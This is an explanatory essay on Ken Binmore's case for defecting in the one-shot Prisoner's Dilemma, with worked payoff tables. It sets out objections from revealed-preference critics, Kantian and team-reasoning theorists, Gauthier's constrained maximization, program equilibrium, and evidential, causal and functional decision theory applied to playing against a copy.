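# Ken Binmore's case for defecting in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

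## Why does Binmore think that defection is obviously rational?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried out such a game on two colleagues in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain it to psychologists at Stanford. Peterson (2015), in *Introduction*, tells the story with two gangsters in separate rooms. If one confesses and the other denies the charges, the one who confesses serves one year and the other twenty. If both confess, they serve ten years each, and if both deny, they serve two. Confessing corresponds to defecting. It shortens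 a gangster's own sentence whatever his partner does, but both serve longer if both confess than if both deny.

A Google Scholar search for "Prisoner's Dilemma" in 2025 returned 62,000 results. Ken Binmore thinks the game deserves none of this attention. He is an English mathematician and economist who works on game theory, the mathematical study of how people should act when the result also depends on what others do. He also ran a British telecom auction that raised $35 billion. His chapter opens Martin Peterson's collection *The Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015).

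Binmore (2015) opens *Why all the fuss?* with a question his mother used to ask when he misbehaved as a child: "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" He would silently answer that it would be bad if everybody did, but that he was not everybody. If his naughtiness had no effect on what anyone else did, he saw no reason to care what would happen if it did. Binmore finds his mother's reasoning in Spinoza and Kant. Spinoza held that treachery is irrational even for a man who could escape death by it, because if reason recommended it to him, it would recommend it to all men. Kant told people to act only on maxims that they could will to be universal laws. Binmore thinks both philosophers were wrong for the same reason as his mother, and that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard way to show it.

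Binmore calls the analysis of the game "trivial". In the chapter, he defends that analysis and explains why the attempts to refute it are fallacies. He is more interested in why some scholars "feel such a deep need to deny the obvious". He suspects that they have rightly noticed that what everybody is doing can sometimes be a very good reason to do the same, and have applied this to a game where it is no reason at all.

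### The give-or-take game

Binmore (2007), in *Game Theory*, a short introduction for general readers, offers a version with no gangsters in it. Alice and Bob each have access to a pot of money. Each can either give the other player $2 from the pot or take $1 from it for themselves, and they choose independently. Giving is the cooperative move and taking is defection (Binmore's labels in that book are "dove" and "hawk"). He assumes for the example that the two care only about money, so that dollars can serve as payoffs. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell:

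| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alice can take $1 for herself, and she gets another $2 if Bob gives it to her. She controls only the $1, which she takes by defecting. If Bob cooperates, she gets $3 by defecting and $2 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting therefore gets her $1 more in both cases. It also costs Bob $2, so if both defect, they each get $1 instead of the $2 they would have got by both cooperating.

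In game theory, one move strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff against every move the other player could make. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating for Alice, and for Bob too because the table is symmetric.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, neither can gain by switching, because a player who cooperates instead drops from 1 to 0.

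In 2007, Binmore argued for caring about Nash equilibria by imagining an authoritative book that tells rational players how to play every game. If the book recommended anything other than an equilibrium, at least one player who expected the others to follow it would do better by ignoring it. He admits that this defence is circular, because Alice plays as she does because of how Bob plays, and vice versa. Many games offer no other justification. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player needs the circular argument, because Alice's best move is the same whatever she believes about Bob, and the same is true for him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she needs to know only her own payoffs, not Bob's or even whether he is rational.

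In his 2007 book, Binmore is impatient with the many writers who took the Prisoner's Dilemma for a "paradox of rationality", a proof that something must be wrong with a theory on which sensible people do worse than fools. He thinks that the game is as unfavorable to cooperation as any game could be, and that rational players fail to cooperate in it because the conditions for rational cooperation are missing. In his view, their failure needs no more explanation than the drowning of people thrown into Lake Michigan with their feet in concrete.

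### Where the payoffs come from

So far the argument works only for people who want dollars. Binmore wants it to work for everyone, whatever their goals, so he turns to revealed preference, the view that payoffs record what a player would choose rather than measure an inner motive. The 2007 book gives the argument in full, and the index to Peterson's collection lists revealed preference on two pages of Binmore's chapter.

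Economists call the numbers in a payoff table utilities. Someone who chooses consistently behaves as though she were maximising something, and Binmore uses "utility" as the name for that something, without assuming that it is pleasure or anything else psychological. He follows David Hume in refusing to call some preferences more rational than others. He goes further than Hume by treating reason purely as a means of avoiding inconsistency, so he counts any consistent behaviour as rational.

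We fill in Alice's payoffs in the table from the choices she makes, or would make, when she faces a problem alone. Suppose she knows for certain that Bob has cooperated. If she would defect, we write a larger number for defecting than for cooperating in that case. We do the same if she would defect knowing that Bob has defected. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if she would defect in both cases.

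Binmore concludes that Alice doesn't need to know what Bob has done. She would defect if she knew that he had cooperated or if she knew that he had defected, so she should also defect when she doesn't know which he did. This inference assumes that Bob's move does not vary with hers.

By "defection is rational", Binmore means only that if Alice would defect on learning Bob's move, whichever it was, she would be inconsistent to cooperate before learning it. This is a very modest claim, weaker than most readers will expect. He isn't saying that selfishness is wise or that Alice ought to want the dollar.

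### Is the argument too easy?

Binmore argued in 2007 that the payoff table defines the game, so if Alice wouldn't defect on a Bob who she knew had cooperated, she isn't playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. He was answering the natural objection that a decent person would not defect on someone who had just cooperated with her. When the objection is about the prisoners, people often appeal to what gangsters in Al Capone's Chicago would have done to an informer, but Binmore regards the stories told about the game as silly decoration.

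In the give-or-take game, suppose Alice values each dollar Bob has at 60 cents of her own. Giving costs her $1 and brings Bob $2, which is worth $1.20 to her, so she comes out 20 cents ahead by giving, whatever Bob does. The dollar payoffs are the same as before, but when the payoff table shows her actual preferences instead, cooperating is her dominant move and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

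The reply is correct, but it protects the claim that rational players defect by restricting it to people whose preferences, including their scruples and affections, still form a Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument can't settle how often two such people meet. In *Kort om spelteori*, a review of the Swedish translation of the 2007 book, the Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström (2014) complains that Binmore never makes clear whether he means the game whose payoffs are money or the one whose payoffs represent preferences. Bergström notes that in the money game, everybody knows the assumption that players care only about money is false.

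The other common objection is that Binmore's conclusion is a tautology and so has no content. If the payoffs just record that Alice would defect, then "Alice will defect" is true by definition. Binmore says this objection always puzzles him, since nobody would dismiss 2 + 2 = 4 on the same grounds.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks that tautologies don't matter, but it is less good against Bergström's sharper version of the objection. Suppose that Alice's preferences are whatever she shows by her behaviour at the moment of play. Then if she gives, she shows that she was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma. On this reading the table describes two people taking money rather than a game, and taking is in no sense more rational than giving. Suppose instead that we infer her preferences from her earlier choices. Then the table is a good guide only if she hasn't changed, and Bergström sees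 nothing irrational in acting in a new way, since people learn from their mistakes.

Binmore can avoid both problems. He takes his data from choices that Alice makes outside the game, so her move in the game is not among them. He also counts choices she *would* make, so the data can reflect her current tastes. But then the argument is no longer quite like 2 + 2 = 4. A person could take the dollar when told that Bob had given, take it when told that Bob had taken, and give when told nothing. She would be odd, and Binmore would call her inconsistent, but such a person is possible. So the argument needs a premise linking what Alice does when she knows Bob's move to what she should do when she doesn't.

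### Can choices define preferences?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks the whole approach starts from a mistake. In *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* (2015), a chapter in the same collection, he argues that preferences are states of mind that combine with beliefs to explain choices, and that behaviour cannot define them. His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, where each player prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates to those in which the other defects. In the give-or-take game, Alice ranks 3 and 2 above 1 and 0. But she doesn't control Bob's move, so she never chooses between those two pairs of outcomes, and no choice of hers in the game could reveal the ranking.

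This hurts the case for defecting less than it might seem. Alice's answers to Binmore's two questions show that she prefers 3 to 2 and 1 to 0, which is enough to make defection dominant. They don't show whether she prefers mutual cooperation (2) to mutual defection (1), and without that preference there is no dilemma. So the method can support the advice to defect without showing that Alice would have any reason to regret following it.

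A defender could reply that an experimenter might offer Alice a choice between $2 for each player and $1 for each. This seems to work for dollars, but it doesn't work when an outcome includes the other player's own decision. Lehtinen (2011) repeats Hausman's example of Darcy's proposal to Elizabeth in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*. Darcy would rather Elizabeth accepted than refused, but nobody can offer him that choice, because if he made it, Elizabeth would not be the one accepting.

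The dispute over revealed preference theory extends well beyond this game. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, called for economists to abandon the notion of revealed preference, and Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, called the theory "completely untenable". Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that its supporters need to make only a small concession. They must consider an agent's mental states to settle which options she is choosing between, but can still treat her preferences as patterns in her choices. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, argues that the recent defences all fail. If the theory does fail, Binmore could still be right that defection is rational, but not for the reason he gives.

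Aki Lehtinen, a philosopher at Helsinki, agrees that players should defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He finds the dominance argument compelling but denies that revealed preference has anything to do with it. He criticizes a claim in another of Binmore's books, *Playing for Real* (2007), where Binmore says it is "nonsense" to explain a player's defection by its higher utility. In Binmore's view, the utility is higher because the player would defect.

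If Binmore means that the players' choices in the game fix the payoffs, Lehtinen thinks this is impossible. Two players who defect end up in one cell of the table, and their behaviour is no evidence of how they rank the other three. We would also have to know how they played before we could write the game down, which would leave nothing to analyse.

On the more charitable reading, the payoffs stand for hypothetical choices, the ones Alice would make if she knew Bob's move. Lehtinen accepts this as a way to define payoffs but denies that it settles how she plays. A game in which Alice knows Bob's move is a different game, and in *Playing Fair* (1994) Binmore himself insisted that theorists should not alter a game while they analyse it. Lehtinen also asks why, if we may consult choices that the players never face, we should consult only the two in which Alice knows Bob's move. If she could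 choose directly between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, she would pick cooperation.

Binmore has a decent answer to that last point. When Alice moves, she actually faces one of the two hypothetical choices, even though she can't tell which, and she never faces the choice between the two corners. But this is an argument about how to reason when you don't know something, and no record of Alice's choices contains it. Lehtinen seems to be right on the main point that the case for defecting rests on the principle of dominance, and that revealed preference at most supplies the payoffs.

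His own route to defection is shorter. Let p be the probability that Bob cooperates, the same whichever move Alice makes. With the give-or-take payoffs (Lehtinen's table is this one with 1 added to every number), her expected payoffs are:

- defect: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- cooperate: 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p

The difference is 1 for every value of p, so anyone who maximises expected payoff defects. This is true whether we inferred her payoffs from her choices or from what she says she wants.

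So if we read the numbers as ordinary preferences, most of Binmore's case still holds. Alice prefers 3 to 2 and 1 to 0, so defecting is better for her whatever the other player does. His answer to the decent person also holds, because Lehtinen agrees that the payoffs should include everything that moves the players, including a guilty conscience. But Binmore's comparison with arithmetic fails, because Lehtinen allows that someone could cooperate in a genuine Prisoner's Dilemma. He would call her irrational, but describing her involves no contradiction.

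A critic can therefore accept every number in the table and still dispute the advice, as the philosopher David Gauthier does. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the chapter that follows Binmore's, Gauthier (2015) grants that defecting maximises each player's expected utility whatever the other does, but he disagrees that this makes defecting rational.

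## Do moral rules, team reasoning or commitment make cooperation rational?

Other critics besides Gauthier accept the payoff table but reject the advice to defect. Followers of Kant hold that reason forbids Alice to act on a rule that she couldn't want everyone to follow. Others tell her to ask what she and Bob should do together, and then to do her share. Gauthier himself argued in the 1980s that she should commit herself to cooperating with anyone who has made the same commitment.

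In *Game Theory*, Binmore criticises one argument for cooperating, that two players who reason alike will choose alike, as "a correct analysis of the wrong game", and he adds that the mistake is commonplace. The criticism is fair whenever someone defends cooperation by changing the payoffs, the moves or the number of players without saying so.

### Kant's rule

Binmore paraphrases Kant's categorical imperative as the claim that it is rational to do what you wish everybody would do. Alice would rather both players cooperated than both defected, so the rule tells her to cooperate. Binmore answers that this is wishful thinking, which is never rational. He is also amazed that nobody holds Kant to account for proposing a principle of rationality without giving reasons for it.

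The remark about reasons is unfair, because Kant spent the last part of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) arguing that a free and rational will must accept the principle, though his argument may well fail.

The charge of wishful thinking depends on how Kant is paraphrased. Kant asks whether Alice could will the rule she is acting on as a law for everybody. If she takes the dollar while hoping that Bob will give, she is following a rule that she wouldn't want him to follow, and she can't point to any difference between them that would excuse her. This criticism doesn't depend on what she expects Bob to do, since she could be sure that he will defect and still think it wrong to make an exception of herself.

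Binmore can reply that making an exception of yourself isn't inconsistent in his sense. He requires only that Alice's choices be consistent with each other, and they can be even if she always defects while wishing that others wouldn't. Kant has a wider idea of reason, but Binmore can fairly ask why anyone who doesn't already share it should adopt it.

The economists Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, put Kant's test into a person's preferences instead. Suppose that Alice plays x and Bob plays y, and write π(x, y) for the dollars she gets. Her utility is then

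u(x, y) = (1 − k)π(x, y) + kπ(x, x)

The first part counts what she actually gets, and the second what she would get if Bob made the same move as her. The number k, her "degree of morality", runs from 0 for a purely selfish person to 1 for a pure Kantian. In the give-or-take game, the formula gives Alice these utilities:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2(1 − k) + 2k = 2 | 0(1 − k) + 2k = 2k |
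| **Alice defects** | 3(1 − k) + 1k = 3 − 2k | 1(1 − k) + 1k = 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice prefers to cooperate when 2 is more than 3 − 2k. If he defects, she prefers to cooperate when 2k is more than 1. Both conditions hold when k exceeds 1/2, so cooperating then strictly dominates defecting. With a k of 3/4, she would give Bob his $2 even if she knew that he had taken his dollar, because she values cooperating while he defects at 1.5 and mutual defection at 1.

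The model doesn't require Alice to believe that her giving will make Bob give. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) notes that a Kantian concern has a similar mathematical effect to that false belief, which psychologists call magical thinking. Binmore uses a similar phrase, "magical reasoning", about Kant. But in *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026), k is the probability that other people switch to your strategy in a hypothetical scenario. It serves only to express your preferences, so Alice can have a k of 3/4 and still know that Bob decides for himself.

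She is making no mistake about the facts, and since Binmore counts any consistent behaviour as rational, he has to count hers. But Binmore is right that she isn't playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, because she would cooperate even if she knew whether Bob had cooperated or defected. The formula changes the payoffs. This shows that a Kantian can be rational, but not that everyone else is irrational, which is what Kant wanted to show.

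Alger and Weibull mainly study which preferences would survive evolution. They assume that people can't see each other's preferences and that the highest-earning types multiply. The stable k then equals the "index of assortativity", which measures how much more likely people of one type are to meet that type than people of another type are. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that k is therefore zero if people meet at random. The index would have to be above 1/2 for evolution to produce players moral enough to prefer cooperating in the give-or-take game.

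There is some evidence that people have such preferences. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Van Leeuwen and Alger had laboratory subjects play social dilemmas and found that two or three preference types described them well. Every type combined some Kantian concern with a dislike of being ahead, of being behind, or both. These results give reason to doubt that dollar payoffs capture what real players want, but Binmore never claimed that they do.

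### What should we do?

In team reasoning, Alice asks "what should we do?", finds the best joint plan and does her part in it, whereas a Kantian asks what she herself should do. *Team reasoning and cooperation* (Gold, 2014), a chapter in a book Binmore co-edited, compares the two most developed versions of the theory, by Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden.

Suppose the team wants the pair to earn as many dollars as possible. Mutual cooperation brings in 4, one-sided cooperation 3 and mutual defection 2, so the best plan is for both to cooperate. If it is common knowledge that both players think of themselves as a team and want what is best for it, each can conclude that she should cooperate. Alice does her part because the plan as a whole is best, without asking whether cooperating is her best reply to Bob.

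The best evidence for team reasoning comes from a different game, Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they fail to match. Everyone can see that they should choose High, but standard game theory can't justify that choice, because High is best only for a player who expects the other to choose High, and the other player is in the same position. Gold and Colman (2018) report in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that virtually everybody in experiments chooses High. Caring about the other player doesn't help to explain this, because the two players' payoffs are equal in every outcome, so weighting them differently changes nothing. Team reasoning solves the problem because each player asks "what should we do?", and the best answer is for both to choose High.

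So team reasoning isn't just a trick for getting people to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gold quotes Binmore as saying in 1994 that one can defend cooperation only by "a wrong analysis of the wrong game", a harsher version of his later complaint. He aimed this at rational cooperation in general, so what follows is a reconstruction of how it would apply to team reasoning.

If Alice wants the largest total for the pair, she prefers to cooperate whether Bob cooperates (a total of 4 rather than 3) or defects (3 rather than 2). Her payoffs should reflect those preferences, and once they do, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the pair chooses as a unit, there is only one player, and no one disputes that this player should pick mutual cooperation, which has the largest total of the four outcomes.

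Gold answers that Binmore assumes without argument that only individuals can be agents. She accepts his view that reason is about achieving one's ends, and she agrees that Alice should defect if she sees the game as a problem "for me". But Alice can also see it as a problem "for us". Gold grants that different payoffs then guide Alice's choice. They differ because the agent has changed, and the original payoffs still describe what Alice wants as an individual.

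Gold also argues that changing the payoffs usually isn't enough. If both players dislike unequal outcomes, for instance, each may want to cooperate with a cooperator and defect on a defector. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria, and the players face a choice much like the one in Hi-Lo. But if Alice and Bob each care as much about the other's dollars as their own, cooperating strictly dominates in the give-or-take game, and they don't need team reasoning. Hi-Lo is better evidence for Gold's view than the Prisoner's Dilemma is.

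Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what Alice should do if Bob may not be thinking as a team member. Bacharach uses ω for the probability that a player thinks in terms of "we". If the team wants the largest total, Alice should cooperate whatever ω is, even if she is certain that Bob will take his dollar and leave her with nothing, because one-sided cooperation yields a total of 3 and mutual defection only 2.

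A team might care about more than the total. Say it values mutual cooperation at 1, mutual defection at 0 and one-sided cooperation at −1. If both players plan to cooperate whenever they think as team members, both will do so with probability ω² and exactly one will with probability 2ω(1 − ω). The plan is worth

ω² − 2ω(1 − ω) = ω(3ω − 2)

This is better than the 0 from mutual defection only if ω is above 2/3.

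On Sugden's account, people reason as a team for mutual advantage, and only when they have reason to believe that the others will too. This protects Alice from being exploited, but it can't satisfy Binmore, because once she is sure that Bob will cooperate, she can get $3 by defecting.

The dispute is therefore about whether she should think as a team member. Gold and Colman think that if she identifies with the team, it is rational for her to do her part, in the same sense of "rational" that game theorists use for individuals. It is much harder to say whether identifying with the team is itself rational. Bacharach thought that identification happens to people as a matter of psychology. Sugden thinks that people choose it, but that the choice can't be judged right or wrong by whether it serves the agent's ends, because those ends depend on whether the agent is the individual or the team.

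The philosopher Susan Hurley wanted a theory of rational choice to cover which unit should act. She pointed out that individuals can see that a group would bring about outcomes they prefer to any they could bring about alone. Gold and Colman doubt that this approach will work, because it relies on the individual's goals to judge the group. Once groups can be agents too, it isn't clear why the individual's goals should come first. They suspect that the reasons for identifying with a group are moral.

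But Binmore has the same problem. A person is also a series of selves at different times, and tonight's self may want a drink that tomorrow's self will regret. Most people think the rational choice is the one that is best for the whole person, even though the present self always makes it. Gold and Colman use this to question why game theory gives individuals a special status. If tonight's self can be rational in doing its part in a plan for a lifetime, it is hard to see why Alice couldn't be rational in doing her part in a plan for two people. The comparison makes team reasoning defensible, but it doesn't show that Alice would be irrational to think only of herself.

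### Can you commit yourself?

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to derive cooperation from individual self-interest. A "straightforward maximizer" always makes the best reply. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with people he expects to cooperate and defects on everyone else. If people can tell which type they are dealing with, only constrained maximizers get the benefits of cooperation, so it is in a person's self-interest to be one.

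The economist Robert Frank explained in *Passions within Reason* (1988) how people might commit themselves to cooperating in practice. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating can resist the temptation, and hard-to-fake signs such as blushing let others see that he has such feelings.

Binmore names neither of them in *Game Theory*, but he attacks this kind of argument as the "transparent disposition fallacy". He imagines that Alice and Bob can each openly commit themselves to one of two dispositions, which he names after film stars. JOHN (Wayne) always defects. CLINT (Eastwood) cooperates if the other player is also committed to CLINT, and otherwise defects. With the give-or-take payoffs, this makes a new game, the Film Star Game:

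| | Bob picks CLINT | Bob picks JOHN |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice picks CLINT** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice picks JOHN** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

CLINT weakly dominates JOHN because it never yields a lower payoff and yields a higher one against another CLINT. If both players choose CLINT, they are in a Nash equilibrium and cooperate. Two JOHNs are also in equilibrium, since neither would gain by switching alone.

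Binmore does not dispute any of this. He objects that Alice is now choosing between CLINT and JOHN, so the argument shows only that picking CLINT is rational in the Film Star Game. It changes nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where she chooses between cooperating and defecting.

He also doubts that people can play the Film Star Game. They would need the willpower to bind themselves in advance, and he says that if rational people had it, rationality would protect them from drug addiction. They would also need to read each other's commitments correctly, but if people could do that, poker would be impossible to play and actors would be out of a job.

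Frank can answer the objection about willpower, because guilt can keep a person honest without it. But guilt belongs in the payoffs. If Alice gains a dollar by defecting on Bob and would pay more than that to avoid the guilt, she doesn't want to defect, so she isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

On reading faces, Gauthier asked for less than Binmore supposes. He allowed people to be "translucent", so that others could judge their type better than by guessing but not perfectly. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools one of them. In all other cases, both players defect. With the give-or-take payoffs, their average earnings are:

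- constrained: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward: 1 + 2rq

Constrained maximizers do better than cheats if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r. If half the population is constrained, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them. If only a tenth is, they must do so more than eleven times as often. Good poker players therefore make Gauthier's condition harder to meet, especially where constrained maximizers are rare, but they don't refute his argument.

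Neither doubt applies to computer programs that can read each other's code, because they need neither willpower nor an honest face. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this case in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium". Alice and Bob each write a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. Like CLINT, the simplest cooperative program cooperates only with a copy of itself. It checks whether the other's code is identical to its own, and defects if it isn't.

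Such a program would defect on another that differed only by a blank space. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues described a more tolerant one, FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if they search for long enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so what it proved would be true. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic, if you can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then you can prove the statement itself. So there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, and both find it.

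These programs show that transparent commitment is possible, so Binmore's doubts about it are doubts about whether people can commit this way. The programs don't refute his logical point, because Alice and Bob are now playing a bigger version of the Film Star Game, in which they choose which program to write.

Gauthier needs another premise to get from there to the Prisoner's Dilemma. On one reading of his proposal, described in *Preference's Progress* (1991), the premise is that we should judge a choice by the disposition it expresses. If it was rational to become a constrained maximizer, then it is rational to cooperate when a constrained maximizer would.

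Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a well-known counterexample to this kind of inference. A robber threatens to harm a man's family unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but the crazy things he does under its influence are not. Gauthier could reply that a constrained maximizer isn't crazy and makes good money. But if Alice can still defect when she comes to move, defecting gets her another dollar, and if she can't, she isn't making a choice that could be called rational.

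### Efficiency before best replies

Gauthier's argument in his 2015 chapter is more direct. He sees a player who passes up the best reply as trying to work with the other player, and points out that the two do better working together than alone. He therefore puts Pareto efficiency before best replies. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-efficient in the give-or-take game, because both players would be better off if both cooperated.

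This leaves Alice with the same moves and payoffs as before, so Binmore can't say that Gauthier has analysed the wrong game. They disagree instead about whether a rational person always makes the best reply.

But efficiency alone doesn't show that Alice should cooperate. The outcome in which she gets 3 and Bob gets 0 is also Pareto-efficient, since any change would make her worse off. Gauthier can rule it out by adding that Bob wouldn't agree to it, because he gets 1 from mutual defection.

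Chicken is harder for Binmore. In his version of the game, Alice and Bob drive towards each other down a street too narrow for them to pass safely unless someone slows down. Suppose they each get 2 if both slow down and 0 if neither does. If only one slows down, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3.

Every outcome except the crash is Pareto-efficient. This time Gauthier can't rule out the lopsided outcomes by arguing that someone would do better without an agreement, because a driver who slows down alone still gets more than in a crash. If Alice aims for the efficient outcome in which only Bob slows down, and Bob aims for the one in which only Alice does, they crash. If Gauthier adds that a fair plan has them both slow down, he is relying on fairness as well as efficiency, and Alice can still get 3 instead of 2 by speeding if she expects Bob to slow down.

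## Should you cooperate with a copy of yourself?

According to the twin argument, Alice could never have got the dollar that Gauthier asks her to pass up. If she and Bob reason alike, they will choose alike, so neither will take while the other gives. They will get $2 each if they cooperate and $1 each if they defect, so each should cooperate.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the argument its best-known form, which he called superrationality, in a 1983 column for *Scientific American*. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, quotes the central step: "If reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone should independently come to that answer." Hofstadter thought that otherwise the answer would be a matter of taste, and reasoning would be nothing like arithmetic. So superrational players of a symmetric game consider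 only the outcomes in which everyone makes the same move, and choose the best of those. When Hofstadter tried a twenty-player Prisoner's Dilemma on his friends and colleagues, fourteen of them defected, including the mathematics writer Martin Gardner, who did so with some regret.

In *Game Theory*, Binmore calls the argument for cooperating with a copy of yourself the "fallacy of the twins". He argues that Alice can't assume that Bob will match her whatever she does, because Bob is rational and one of the two moves is irrational. If she made that move, he wouldn't follow her. Binmore accepts the argument for genetic twins if the question is which inherited behaviour best promotes their fitness, but he says that such a game has only one player. Some people weaken the argument and suppose only that Alice and Bob will probably match. He replies that any correlation means that they aren't choosing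 independently, so they aren't playing the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The point about rationality is a good answer to Hofstadter. Two rational players may well make the same move, but only because both choose the rational one, and the fact that they match doesn't show which move that is. If defecting is rational, they will match by both defecting.

The blog post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that common knowledge of rationality makes the players replicas of each other, at least in how they decide. Game theorists can't easily dismiss this, because they seem to need a similar assumption. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that rationality and full information don't guarantee that players will reach a game's only Nash equilibrium. Each player apparently also has to be able to replicate the other's deliberation, or at least its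 conclusion. But Alice could replicate Bob's deliberation perfectly and find that it ends in defection.

An actual copy is harder for Binmore to deal with, because nobody has to assume that the copy is rational. If Bob runs the same program as Alice on the same information, he will match her choice even when she makes a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such players replicas to distinguish them from real twins, whom psychologists have also studied playing the game. Those twins cooperate more than strangers do, though apparently not because of this argument.

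### Three ways to weigh a choice

Decision theorists disagree about what Alice should do against a copy because they disagree about what she should imagine when she asks how things would go if she cooperated. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare three theories. All of them tell her to maximise expected utility, but they use different probabilities:

- Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good the news would be that one had chosen it. It uses P(outcome | act), the probability of the outcome given that she performs the act.
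- Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about. In one common version it uses P(outcome | do(act)). The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, changes the act and whatever the act causes, and leaves everything else alone.
- Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, says to choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run. It uses P(outcome | do(my procedure's output = act)).

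Suppose that Bob is a copy of Alice, perhaps an imperfect one, who matches her move with probability p. If Alice follows evidential theory, her two moves are worth:

- cooperate: 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p
- defect: 1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

Cooperating is better when p is above 3/4. With a perfect copy, it is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's twin case, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. An evidential agent cooperates there if p is above 0.5005, so her twin needs to match her choice only slightly more often than a coin would.

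If Alice follows causal theory, she holds Bob's move fixed, because nothing she does in her room can change it. Defecting then gains her $1 whether he cooperates or defects, just as it would against a stranger. She may be certain that Bob, as her copy, will make the same move she does, and so expect him to defect when she does, but she denies that he would have cooperated if she had.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain functional theory with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if you imagine one correctly showing a different answer, you have to imagine the other showing it too, since both depend on the same sum. Similarly, Alice and an exact copy of her follow the same procedure to choose their moves, so either both cooperate and she gets $2, or both defect and she gets $1. She therefore cooperates, without assuming that she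 can influence what her copy does.

Functional theory differs from evidential theory in what it recommends. Suppose Alice has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She then gets a letter from a blackmailer who is honest and very good at predicting her. He sent it only because either the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or it has termites and she won't pay. An evidential agent pays, because paying would be strong evidence that her house has no termites. A functional agent refuses, as a causal agent does, because the termites don't depend on how she reasons.

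An agent who follows functional decision theory and faces an imperfect copy of herself has to ask why their moves match. If they both defect because hot weather makes them irritable, the correlation gives her no reason to cooperate. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) think that evidential decision theory takes too many correlations into account and causal decision theory too few.

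Some evidential theorists would also defect. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the "tickle defence", the argument that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has any evidence her act could give her about their causes. If Alice notices that she is inclined to defect, she already has evidence that Bob will defect too, and defecting gives her no further evidence.

Binmore finds the twin argument in elections too. Pundits tell a voter to count the votes of the 10,000 people who think as she does along with her own. He answers that those people won't stay at home because she does. A causal decision theorist would agree. Yudkowsky and Soares instead say that agents who follow functional decision theory can form successful voting coalitions, though this would work only among voters whose decisions come from the same reasoning, which liking the same candidate doesn't guarantee.

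### Is it still a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Binmore could accept all these calculations and still say that they concern a different game, because Alice and her copy don't choose independently. But Schwarz's chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes three kinds of independence. Two moves are causally independent if neither influences the other. They are probabilistically independent for Alice if learning her own move wouldn't change how likely she thinks Bob is to cooperate. They are logically independent if all four combinations of moves are logically possible.

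When Alice and her copy sit in separate rooms, their moves are causally independent but not probabilistically independent. The usual story requires only that the prisoners can't communicate or see each other's move, which makes their moves causally independent. Binmore must also require probabilistic independence if "any correlation at all" disqualifies the game.

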